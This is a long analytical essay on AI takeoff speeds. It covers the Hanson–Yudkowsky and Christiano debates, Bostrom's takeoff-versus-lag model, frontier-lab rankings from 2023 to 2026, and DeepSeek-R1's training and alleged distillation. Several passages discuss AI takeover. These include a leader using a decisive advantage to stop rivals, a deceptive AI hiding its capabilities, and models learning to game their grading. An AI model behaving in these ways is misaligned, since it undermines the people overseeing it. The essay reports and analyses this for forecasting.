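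Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* retells one of the report's main examples, a partly hypothetical argument with the futurist Ray Kurzweil about Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Yudkowsky took the interval to be 18 months. Kurzweil expected the trend to continue even after superintelligence, and Yudkowsky asked why minds that think a million times faster than humans should still need 18 months. Such minds would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and all the thinking time from Socrates's birth to Alan Turing's death would take them 20.9 hours. The example makes it hard to believe that progress would continue at its old pace, although faster minds might still have to wait for factories and experiments.

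The report therefore strengthens the case for fast growth much more than the case for local growth. High returns could set off an explosion across a whole industry if its members shared their improvements. Yudkowsky now conceded that makers of chess programs had benefited from each other's techniques, though he still expected one system to pull ahead.

### Bostrom's comparison of takeoff and lag

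In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a simpler reason to expect a single winner. He compared the length of the takeoff with the lag between the leading project and its nearest rival. If the takeoff is shorter than the lag, the leader finishes before anyone else starts. It may then have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of the world's future. If the takeoff is much longer than the lag, several projects go through it together, perhaps without any of them getting far ahead.

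To gauge the typical lag between a leader and a runner-up, Bostrom looked at twentieth-century races for strategically important technologies. The runner-up usually followed within a few months to a few years. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did. The United States launched its first satellite about four months after the Soviet Union, and sent an astronaut into space less than a month after Yuri Gagarin's flight. The Soviet Union was about five years behind the United States with missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads.

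As an illustration, take a lag of four months and suppose that a takeoff multiplies capability by 1,000 at a steady exponential rate. The leader's advantage when it finishes depends heavily on how long the takeoff lasts:

| Length of takeoff | Leader's position when the follower starts | Follower's position when the leader finishes | Leader's advantage at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | Finished about 16 weeks ago | Not started | 1,000 times |
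| One year | A third of the way through | Two-thirds of the way through | 10 times |
| Ten years | 3% of the way through | 97% of the way through | 1.26 times |

In the first case, the leader is a thousand times as capable as anyone else for about four months, and could use that time to stop its rivals from ever starting. In the last case, its lead is about as large as leads in ordinary business. The one-year case is hard to judge because nobody knows whether a tenfold advantage, or a 100-fold one if capability grows a million-fold in that year, is decisive. The answer probably depends on who has the factories, weapons and allies. The comparison of takeoff scenarios lists the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as expecting something of this kind, a decisive advantage without a sudden jump past the rest of the world.

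The four-month lag could change. Spying, published research and staff who change jobs shorten it, and secrecy lengthens it. It could also grow during the takeoff, once the leader's AI does most of the work and outside researchers have little to add.

### How the side predictions have aged

None of this has been tested directly, but Hanson and Yudkowsky also made conflicting predictions about how AI would develop before any takeoff. In 2023 a member of the forum LessWrong scored these predictions and gave Hanson a slight edge overall. Other members disputed several of the verdicts.

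Yudkowsky was clearly right about Cyc, since no leading AI system needs its hand-written facts. He also did better than Hanson in expecting AI to arrive before emulations of human brains, although neither had been confident about this.

Hanson predicted the role of computing power better than Yudkowsky did. After the 2011 debate he wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. The next year AlexNet, a neural network for recognising images, started the modern AI boom by running a fairly old kind of method on graphics chips. The computation used in the largest training runs then doubled about every six months until 2020, which would have greatly surprised anyone who thought a human-level mind could run on an old desktop. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that researchers use so much hardware because they haven't found the best algorithms, and that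 researchers in 2008 would have gained more from today's papers than from today's chips. That may be true, but it doesn't vindicate the forecast that a small team could do without the hardware.

Who was right about sharing is more contested. Developers have largely settled on one architecture, the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with text, speech and images. That supports Hanson on sharing methods. The evidence on sharing learned content is mixed. Developers can attach a vision model to a language model, and can sometimes merge two models by averaging their parameters. But averaging generally requires models that began from the same partly trained network, and companies still train most major models from scratch. Distillation partly fits both forecasts. The follower's model has to learn from examples, as Yudkowsky expected, but the leader's model writes those examples, so the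 leader's abilities still spread.

The hardest question to judge is how much AI progress depends on human-made content. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play the board game Go better than any human without studying human games, and Yudkowsky cited this as strong evidence for his view. Hanson thought it was weak evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content. Language models are far more general, and their dependence on human writing favours Hanson's view. But they learn many different skills with one fairly simple architecture, which seems closer to Yudkowsky's picture of intelligence.

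The number of insights is also in dispute. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described GPT-4 as the sum of hundreds of small improvements on GPT-3, which resembles Hanson's view. Others attribute the improvement mainly to a large increase in scale and one or two ideas that researchers will later be able to state simply.

### Parity before self-improvement

Yudkowsky's forecast was about what happens once an AI can strongly improve itself. In December 2008 he allowed that, before then, researchers might improve an AI fairly smoothly, even up to average human ability, if it lacked the insight to improve itself. He considered this unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree. He ruled out programmers taking such an AI past the level of a very smart human, to somewhat beyond any human, without setting off an intelligence explosion.

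A close race between AI companies before that point is therefore only weak evidence against him. As a made-up example, say the chance of such a race is 90% if capabilities will stay spread out and 60% if one system will eventually pull ahead. Someone who began by thinking the two outcomes equally likely should then, on seeing the close race, raise their probability that capabilities will stay spread out from 50% to 60%.

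The reasons a race is close can be more informative than the fact that it is close. Yudkowsky expected gains to stay local partly because AIs would be too different to share them. If rivals stay close by copying each other's methods, that reason is weaker, at least until a leader keeps its methods secret. A short lag also leaves fewer ways for Bostrom's single winner to emerge, since the takeoff has to be faster to outrun the followers, but it would not prevent one if the takeoff lasted only a week.

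### Christiano's gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, doubts that takeoff will have a clear starting point. In a 2018 essay he argued that AI mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. Even a programming assistant speeds up AI research a little, and better ones will speed it up more. By late 2026, AI was doing a growing share of the leading labs' research. A close race at this stage is stronger evidence about takeoff on Christiano's view than on Yudkowsky's, because on Christiano's view takeoff may already have begun.

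Christiano expects world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, to double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Growth would therefore average about 19% a year over those four years before the first year of 100% growth. Astral Codex Ten reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. He also accepts the central thesis of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and expects an explosion, but with enough visible change beforehand that no single project leaves the rest of the world behind.

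Yudkowsky replied that "before" might mean a month or even an hour. He argued that a small change in a feedback loop can have a huge effect, as with the uranium pile. Governments may also keep useful AI off the market, and a deceptive AI may hide what it can do, so output could look ordinary until very late. He also pointed to the step from chimpanzees to humans, which took about seven million of the roughly 500 million years since complex animals appeared. Scaled to the history of AI research, that is about one year. Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so large gains remained available. AI companies constantly look for useful abilities, so they are less likely to miss easy ones.

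Christiano makes the stronger argument about chimpanzees, but Yudkowsky's point about hidden progress is harder to dismiss. It also makes his view difficult to test, because both men expect fairly steady growth until near the end. After a long search for a question they disagreed on, they bet on how soon an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Yudkowsky thought an early win slightly more likely than Christiano did. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, which is some evidence about the speed of progress but very little about whether one project will pull far ahead of the others.

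Christiano expects a gradual takeoff but still worries about the outcome. Forbes Australia reported in November 2026 that he had told an audience in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". In a takeover, AI systems seize control from people, which they could do without any one system getting far ahead of the others. He worries that training rewards high scores rather than real help, and that models are learning to game the grading. Companies that train their models in similar ways could all have this problem at once.

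The main claims in this dispute apply at different stages, so the same evidence can count heavily against one and hardly at all against another:

| Claim | Source | When it applies | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system leaves all others far behind within weeks, or at most about two years | Yudkowsky | Once AI can do AI theory as well as human researchers | AI does most AI research for several years and the leading projects stay close |
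| Self-improvement either stalls or explodes | Yudkowsky | Once AI can strongly improve itself | AI improves itself for years at a steady, moderate pace |
| A few insights matter more than hardware and content | Yudkowsky | Before and during takeoff | Leading systems keep needing more computing power and more human-made data |
| AIs of different design can't easily trade what they learn | Yudkowsky | Before and early in takeoff | Rivals quickly acquire a leader's abilities from its methods or outputs |
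| A takeoff shorter than the lag can give the leader a decisive advantage | Bostrom | During takeoff | A project finishes before its rivals start and still can't dominate them |
| World output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one | Christiano | Before and during takeoff | Output doubles in one year with no complete four-year doubling before it |

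## From GPT-4's lead to a close field of labs, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and for about a year no other company offered a model as good. No company has had such a long lead since. In the winter of 2025–26 the leading company changed every few weeks, and by spring four companies were within about two months of each other.

### GPT-4's year in front

The size of OpenAI's early lead is easiest to see on Arena, a website where people type in a request, compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like the Elo ratings of chess players. If model A's rating is d points above model B's, A should win a share

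P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the votes between them, leaving ties aside. Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one, or 91%. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI's best model had a rating of 1,322 in early 2023 and Google's had 1,117. With d = 205, voters should prefer OpenAI's answers about 76% of the time.

In December 2023 Google announced Gemini Ultra, with scores above GPT-4's on most standard benchmarks, but it didn't release the model until February 2024. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus a month later, and before the end of March the model had narrowly overtaken OpenAI's best on Arena, a stronger version of GPT-4 than the March 2023 original. The ECI fits this timing, with the original GPT-4 at about 126 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 by definition.

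Later leads were much shorter. OpenAI regained the lead, and its first reasoning model, o1-preview, held it from September 2024. In February 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had quickly learned to train reasoning models, came within five rating points of OpenAI's best. (Stanford HAI writes in one place that DeepSeek surpassed the top American systems, but the ratings it prints are 1,400 for DeepSeek and 1,405 for OpenAI.) Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released that March, then reached first place.

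After that, the lead on the ECI changed hands faster. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI had the highest score from August 2025, Google from 18 November, OpenAI from 11 December, Google from 19 February 2026 and OpenAI again from 5 March. Google's November model raised the record by more than three points, but no later release through the end of March raised it by more than 1.7, or about six weeks of progress at the average pace. Anthropic never led in those months but came close. On 5 February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, and Anthropic's model scored 0.6 points less.

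### The Arena ratings of March 2026

Anthropic did lead on Arena. Stanford HAI gives these ratings for each company's best model:

| Company | Rating, March 2026 | Points behind Anthropic | Anthropic's expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,503 | – | – |
| xAI | 1,495 | 8 | 51% |
| Google | 1,494 | 9 | 51% |
| OpenAI | 1,481 | 22 | 53% |
| Alibaba | 1,449 | 54 | 58% |
| DeepSeek | 1,424 | 79 | 61% |

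Only four companies were within 25 points of each other. Some reports give the number as six, probably because Stanford HAI's summary mentions these four and then lists six companies as the top tier. That list leaves out ByteDance, whose Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview scored 1,464 and was the best Chinese model at the time.

Stanford HAI describes the 39 Elo points between Anthropic and ByteDance as a lead of 2.7%, and concludes that the gap between the United States and China has effectively closed. The percentage is meaningless because Elo ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the lead to 1.6% without changing any predicted win rate. The win rate is a better guide, and a 39-point lead means the higher-rated model is expected to win 56% of the time.

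But voters will split about evenly between two models that both answer most people's questions well, even if one is much better at harder work. This seems to be happening on Arena. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly summary of Arena's tables, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a rating of 1,503 in late November, the same as in March. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, has 1,502. On the ECI, the newer model is about 18 points ahead, which is more than a year of progress. Arena would probably show a close field even if one company had pulled well ahead on difficult tasks.

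Companies can also tune their models to Arena. An analysis cited by Stanford HAI argues that companies may be able to test and swap model variants away from the public leaderboard. It also found that extra training on Arena-style data improves a model's results on Arena-style tests. In 2025 critics accused Meta of using special variants of Llama 4 to raise its ranking, but Meta disputed some of the accusations.

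### The same spring on the ECI

The ECI uses fixed tests rather than votes, so it can still measure progress that Arena's users don't notice. These are the highest-scoring models that each company had released by 23 April 2026.

| Company | Model and release date | ECI | Interval | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April 2026 | 159.4 | 155.8–167.5 | None |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 | None |
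| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 | 156.2 | 153.1–164.1 | 1.8 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark, 8 April 2026 | 155.1 | 151.5–163.7 | 2.0 months |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 | 5.0 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max Preview, 20 April 2026 | 150.2 | 147.0–159.1 | 6.4 months |
| xAI | Grok 4, 9 July 2025 | 147.4 | 144.4–154.3 | Little or none |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2, 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | 143.3–152.5 | At least 7.5 months |

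The top four intervals all include 155.8 to 163.7. As with Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, this overlap makes the order look less certain than it is. But even if the order is right, the lags are short.

Both measures place OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in a close group, but they differ on the fourth member, which was xAI on Arena and Meta on the ECI. xAI's newer models had no ECI score, and Meta's Arena rating in March was only 1,335. Meta was more than 19 months behind the ECI's trend line in February, and one release in April cut that gap to about two months.

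### The leaders in autumn 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led Arena through August and was narrowly ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro on the ECI. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, was out by early September. OpenAI then took the lead with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166 to Fable 5.1's 164 in the first results. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* broke those results down by subject. Astra was well ahead in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164.

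On 23 October three companies had models within three points of the top score. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported scores of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 168 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and 166 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A three-point gap is small but probably real. Using Epoch AI's new statistical method, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimated a 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1, but only a 72% probability that it is more capable than Opus 5.5.

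Anthropic pulled ahead on 9 November with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. Its five-point lead over Astra equals about four months of average progress, and Bogaart and colleagues note that the score is above the earlier trend for reasoning models. OpenAI followed within about a week with GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis ranked it second to Fable 5.2 on its own combined index, with about 62 points, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

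### Two companies or several

Some observers think that only OpenAI and Anthropic still matter. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argued this in the spring. The essay counted five companies able to spend billions of dollars on a leading model, but judged that Google, Meta and xAI were getting too little for their money. It cited an informal survey in which fewer than 1% of respondents preferred Google's Gemini as a coding tool. It also cited reports that several Google DeepMind engineers had threatened to leave if they had to stop using Anthropic's Claude.

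Better evidence came in November from GDPx, a benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis with 206 difficult tasks in fields such as chip design, finance, biology and software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 16.4% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 10.9% for Gemini 4 Carbon, the best model from any other company. Astra led Fable by about six tasks and Carbon by about 17. Safety filters sometimes stop the OpenAI and Anthropic models from attempting biology and cybersecurity tasks, so their real advantage may be larger. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also reports that these two models top the ECI.

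Google is nevertheless close behind. Gemini 4 Argon, released on 13 October, matched the ECI score of Fable 5.1, which was at least five weeks older. Gemini 4 Carbon joined Arena in the week of Fable 5.2's release, and no model had scored 60 on Artificial Analysis' current index before that month. Google therefore trails by between days and a few weeks on general tests. On GDPx it trails by at least three weeks, because Claude Opus 5.5, which was already out by 23 October, scored 12%. The score gap on GDPx is much more worrying for Google than the lag. But Kan and colleagues admit that they wrongly predicted Gemini's demise earlier in the year, and Google rose from 157 to 166 on the ECI in less than two months.

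Meta is harder to rank. Its Muse Wonder had an Arena rating of 1,512 in late November, five points above Anthropic's best and 15 below Google's. Arena distinguishes little between strong models, so the rating shows only that people like Muse Wonder's answers. The model isn't in the top ten on Arena's separate web development table. Second Thoughts saw no obvious reason to believe that Meta would ever produce a leading general model, but Muse Spark's two-month lag already made that look too harsh.

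xAI has fallen behind. Its Grok 4.7 joined the web-development table in the last week of November in 29th place, with 1,639 points against 1,822 for Fable 5.2. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is still ahead of it at 1,658, and IT之家 had listed Kimi K3 on the same table by 2 August. xAI's lag on this measure is therefore almost four months at the very least. A year and a half earlier it had been level with the leaders.

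The position of the Chinese companies depends on the task. In Arena's web development table, Alibaba's Qwen4 Max is only 12 points behind OpenAI's best model, well within the margin of error. In its table for agents, which carry out longer tasks with software tools, Qwen4 Max has a net improvement score of 7%, compared with about 14% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 27% for Fable 5.2. On the ECI, Moonshot lagged by five months in spring and Alibaba by six. Second Thoughts puts the practical lag closer to eight months, because Chinese models tend to do better on benchmarks than in use. An estimate of about five to eight months seems reasonable, with a longer lag on agents than on chat.

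So fewer companies are at the frontier than Arena's rankings suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic lead on the hardest work, Google could catch them with one good release, and the other companies are further back. This order is not very stable. Google looked like the leader at the end of 2025, and few people expected much of Meta in March 2026.

### Why rivals keep up

Hanson expected small gaps between rivals where information leaks, where they depend on each other for inputs and where they own shares in each other. All of this happens in AI. Most leading companies buy chips from Nvidia, while Google designs its own and relies on Broadcom to produce them. When xAI couldn't make use of its huge Colossus 1 data centre, it began handing the centre over to Anthropic. Amazon, an early investor in Anthropic, also sells access to OpenAI's models, and Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* quotes an investor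 who owns stakes in both labs. Rivals also use each other's products. If Google's engineers write code faster with Claude, some of Anthropic's progress helps Google catch up.

Every company covered here builds on the transformer, which Google's researchers published in 2017. But published research explains little of why the field is so close in 2026, since the leading American companies now rarely describe their important advances. Chinese companies publish many of theirs, which helps the leaders as well as the followers.

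Staff who change jobs carry knowledge that companies don't publish, including which ideas failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI's former chief technology officer started Thinking Machines in 2025, and a small model from that company ranked one place above Grok 4.7 in the web-development table. Researchers also talk at conferences and parties, and a rival may need only a hint that some method works.

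Capital buys chips and pays staff, but it isn't enough by itself. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5.0 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5. Both estimates are speculative, but xAI was clearly not short of computing power. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored 2.6 points higher. Meta had plenty of money when it fell far behind, and it recovered after setting up a new lab in 2025 and hiring researchers from its competitors. These two cases don't prove much, but they suggest that people and methods have lately limited the American companies more than chips have.

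Chips matter more for Chinese companies. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Training a good model may need only a modest share of that, but serving millions of agents and running many experiments needs far more.

### What could pull the leaders apart

Leading models now cost billions of dollars, which keeps most companies out of the race. Second Thoughts argues that a good model also brings customers, whose money brings investment, staff and computing power for the next one. The essay cites an estimate that OpenAI has about twice as much contracted future data-centre capacity as Anthropic. If this effect is strong, a small lead in capability could become a large lead in resources, and the ECI would show it only later.

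So far customers have switched too quickly for the loop to keep favoring one company. Axios reports that OpenAI looked unbeatable until autumn 2025, when Google began taking some of its market, and that by spring 2026 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from businesses. Anthropic reached its end-of-2026 revenue target eight months early, while OpenAI missed internal targets. Several large buyers told Axios that they avoid long commitments to one model so they can switch. Revenue can still concentrate in two companies while shifting between them, which is roughly what Second Thoughts expects.

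AI that speeds up AI research could be a stronger force. The leading companies can use their best models before anyone else, including models they hold back from the public. A rival with access only to older models would do its research more slowly, and the gap would widen. The public scores don't clearly show this yet. The leader's margin over the third company was about three ECI points in both April and October, although AI was doing more of the research by October. Fable 5.2's jump in November may be the first sign of a widening gap, or just one unusually good release.

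### The leader in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, depends on this kind of widening. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which concentrates on AI that can do AI research. The other companies are three to nine months behind OpenBrain.

A critic objected that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were too close for the scenario to assume a single front-runner, and that leaks and staff moves would keep them close. One of the scenario's authors replied that the race was closer than expected and that this counted against the assumption. The author still thought it a reasonable guess, saying that the closeness was partly due to OpenAI faltering and that a return to normal could give one company a lead of a couple of months within a few years.

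The three-month lead the scenario assumed was too long for public models during most of 2025 and 2026. The best models OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had in April were all within two months of the frontier when they were released. Fable 5.2's five-point lead, equivalent to about four months, was within the scenario's range, but if GPT-6.2 Astra's first place on GDPx is a fair guide, it lasted only until OpenAI's next release. But the assumption is about what companies have internally, and release dates are weak evidence of that.

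### What the case does for each forecast

Hanson's forecast that no project would get vastly ahead has held for public models. He made it for developers who share a great deal, but it held even after the leading companies stopped publishing much. He also claimed that more competition leaves the best only slightly ahead of the second best but well ahead of the average. This fits the field of late 2026 quite well, with a few companies close together at the top and others with large budgets months behind.

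The case is stronger evidence against Yudkowsky's reasons than against his conclusion. He expected differences in design to stop projects from absorbing each other's gains, but Meta and Google have each closed most of a large gap within a few months. He could still be right about the jump he predicted, which would come later.

The short lags matter most in Bostrom's comparison. If we again assume a takeoff that multiplies capability by 1,000 over one year at a steady rate, a company two months ahead of its rival would finish with about three times the rival's capability, and a company six months ahead with about 32 times. The same takeoff could therefore leave several American companies in rough balance with each other and far ahead of every Chinese one.

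## DeepSeek-R1 and the copying of reasoning models

OpenAI previewed o1, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024 and kept its training method secret. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, DeepSeek released R1, which scored similarly to o1 in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek also released R1's parameters and a paper explaining how to train such a model. The length of OpenAI's lead depended partly on how much it had revealed about o1 and how hard the rest was to work out.

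### What OpenAI revealed

*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of o1, says the company used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training adjusts its parameters to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The post's graphs show o1's accuracy rising steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o.

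OpenAI didn't explain which problems it trained the model on, how it rewarded the model's attempts or how much computation it used. It published a few example chains of thought but showed users only summaries. Its stated reasons for hiding the originals included competitive advantage, user experience and its wish to monitor them for signs of manipulation.

Even so, rivals now knew that the approach worked and that doing more of it gave better results. Knowing this can save researchers a lot of time, because they rarely know in advance which ideas will fail. DeepSeek's team, for example, also tried scoring each step of the reasoning and searching through trees of partial answers, and had little success with either.

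### How DeepSeek trained R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model trained only to continue text. They gave it problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic whose answers a computer can check. For example, a program can compare the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one, or run the model's code on test cases. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for keeping to the required format. At this stage the researchers did not grade the reasoning or show the model worked solutions. They also avoided using another AI model to judge the reasoning, because a model in training tends to find answers that such a judge overrates.

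The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with other attempts at the same problem. The model writes 16 attempts, which earn rewards r₁ to r₁₆. The advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

Ignoring the format reward, if four attempts are correct and receive 1 while the other twelve receive 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success is weighted more heavily. The algorithm then makes the text of above-average attempts more likely and that of below-average ones less likely. It limits the size of each change and penalises the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself. Unlike an older algorithm, GRPO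 doesn't need a second model, usually about as large, to predict the rewards.

If all 16 attempts fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing. Before training, the model's average success rate on the AIME was 15.6%. At that rate on a given problem, it has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. At a rate of 1%, the chance is only 15%. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on a model that is already fairly good. Guo and colleagues found that two much smaller models hardly improved on the AIME and their longer answers became repetitive.

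The main run lasted 10,400 steps with 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million in total. The model's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it went back over its own work, using words such as "wait" and "mistake" five to seven times as often as before.

The output of this model, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, the researchers selected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions and used people and another model to make them more readable. They trained V3-Base on these solutions, then ran a new round of reinforcement learning. From the improved model they collected about 600,000 correct solutions, to which they added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation. They trained V3-Base on all 800,000 and finished with reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless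 answers.

DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to distill R1 into smaller open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME after training on these examples, while the same base model scored only 47.0% when it was trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead.

### R1 beside o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the 17 December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1. It took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China. Scores are percentages except for Codeforces, which rates programmers on a scale like the one in chess.

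| Benchmark | What it tests | o1-preview, September 2024 | o1, December 2024 | R1, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 44.6 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces | Competition programming | 1,258 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| LiveCodeBench | Newer programming problems | – | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | – | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Code editing in several languages | – | 61.7 | 53.3 |
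| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 73.3 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA | Recall of obscure facts | – | 47.0 | 30.1 |

R1's lead over o1 on the AIME was about a tenth of a problem out of 15. On the 2025 exam, held after R1 was trained, R1 averaged 11.3 correct answers and o1 averaged 12.0. R1 had clearly caught up on problems whose answers computers can check, but it had learned far fewer facts than o1.

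The lag therefore depends on the test. R1 matched the December version of o1 in mathematics only 34 days after that version's date. In science, it still scored slightly below o1-preview's September result, a lag of more than 130 days. OpenAI's internal lead was also longer than the gap between release dates, because its September post already reported the 74% AIME score for a version of o1 it had not yet released.

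### What the $294,000 leaves out

In a later revision of their paper, Guo and colleagues put the computing time for R1 at 147,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which would cost $294,000 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, the remaining training of R1 took 41,000, and preparing the examples took 5,000.

The largest omission by far is V3-Base. It has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations here. If each chip managed 400 trillion useful operations a second, that would take about 2.3 million chip-hours and cost $4.6 million at the same rental rate. On this rough estimate, the reasoning training was about 6% of the total.

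The figure also excludes salaries, trial runs on a smaller model and failed approaches. It is a good estimate of the cost of adding reasoning to a strong model when the method is already known. A company without a strong model would have had to spend far more.

### How much of R1 was copied

Everyone learned on the day of the announcement that o1 worked, which probably encouraged DeepSeek. But its researchers developed most of what they needed themselves. They had published GRPO in early 2024, months before o1, and they finished V3-Base in December.

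There is little sign that DeepSeek trained R1 on o1's outputs. OpenAI had hidden o1's chains of thought, and V3-Base's training text ended in July 2024. That text did include many web pages containing answers from OpenAI's earlier models. Guo and colleagues write that they hadn't added such answers deliberately, but that V3-Base may have picked up some knowledge from them. DeepSeek also ran its reinforcement learning on a small mathematics model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before anyone could have trained it on o1's reasoning. After this training, the model scored 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own finished version. All this evidence comes from DeepSeek, but it suggests that R1 was at least as much a parallel discovery as an imitation. A company starting with less than DeepSeek had would have needed longer than the 130 days between the releases of o1-preview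 and R1.

Copying R1 was much easier. Its paper gave other companies the method and described several failed attempts. Staff who left could take further knowledge with them, and at least five of R1's contributors had left DeepSeek by the time the paper was revised. R1's open weights let others skip the training. DeepSeek had also benefited from open weights, because it distilled R1 into base models that Alibaba and Meta had paid to train. A developer can try to stop rivals from collecting a closed model's outputs, but it can't take back weights that others have downloaded.

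### The distillation accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It alleges that the companies used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed their requests with those of ordinary customers.

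| Company | Exchanges alleged | Compared with the 800,000 examples used to distill R1 | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 0.2 times | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 4 times | Agents, programming, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 16 times | Programming agents, use of software tools |

The comparison is rough, because many exchanges may have produced no usable training example. But if the allegations are right, the two larger totals would be more than enough to matter. DeepSeek's total is small, but it used some of its prompts for an especially valuable purpose. It asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which partly gets around a developer's decision to hide the original reasoning.

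Anthropic bases the accusations on network addresses, reports from other companies and details attached to the requests, some of which it says matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't easily check this evidence, and Anthropic has an interest in the result because it competes with these companies and cites the case as a reason for export controls it already supported. It acknowledges that distillation is a common and legitimate method that leading companies use on their own models. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic's complaint about false accounts is easier to defend than a complaint about distillation itself.

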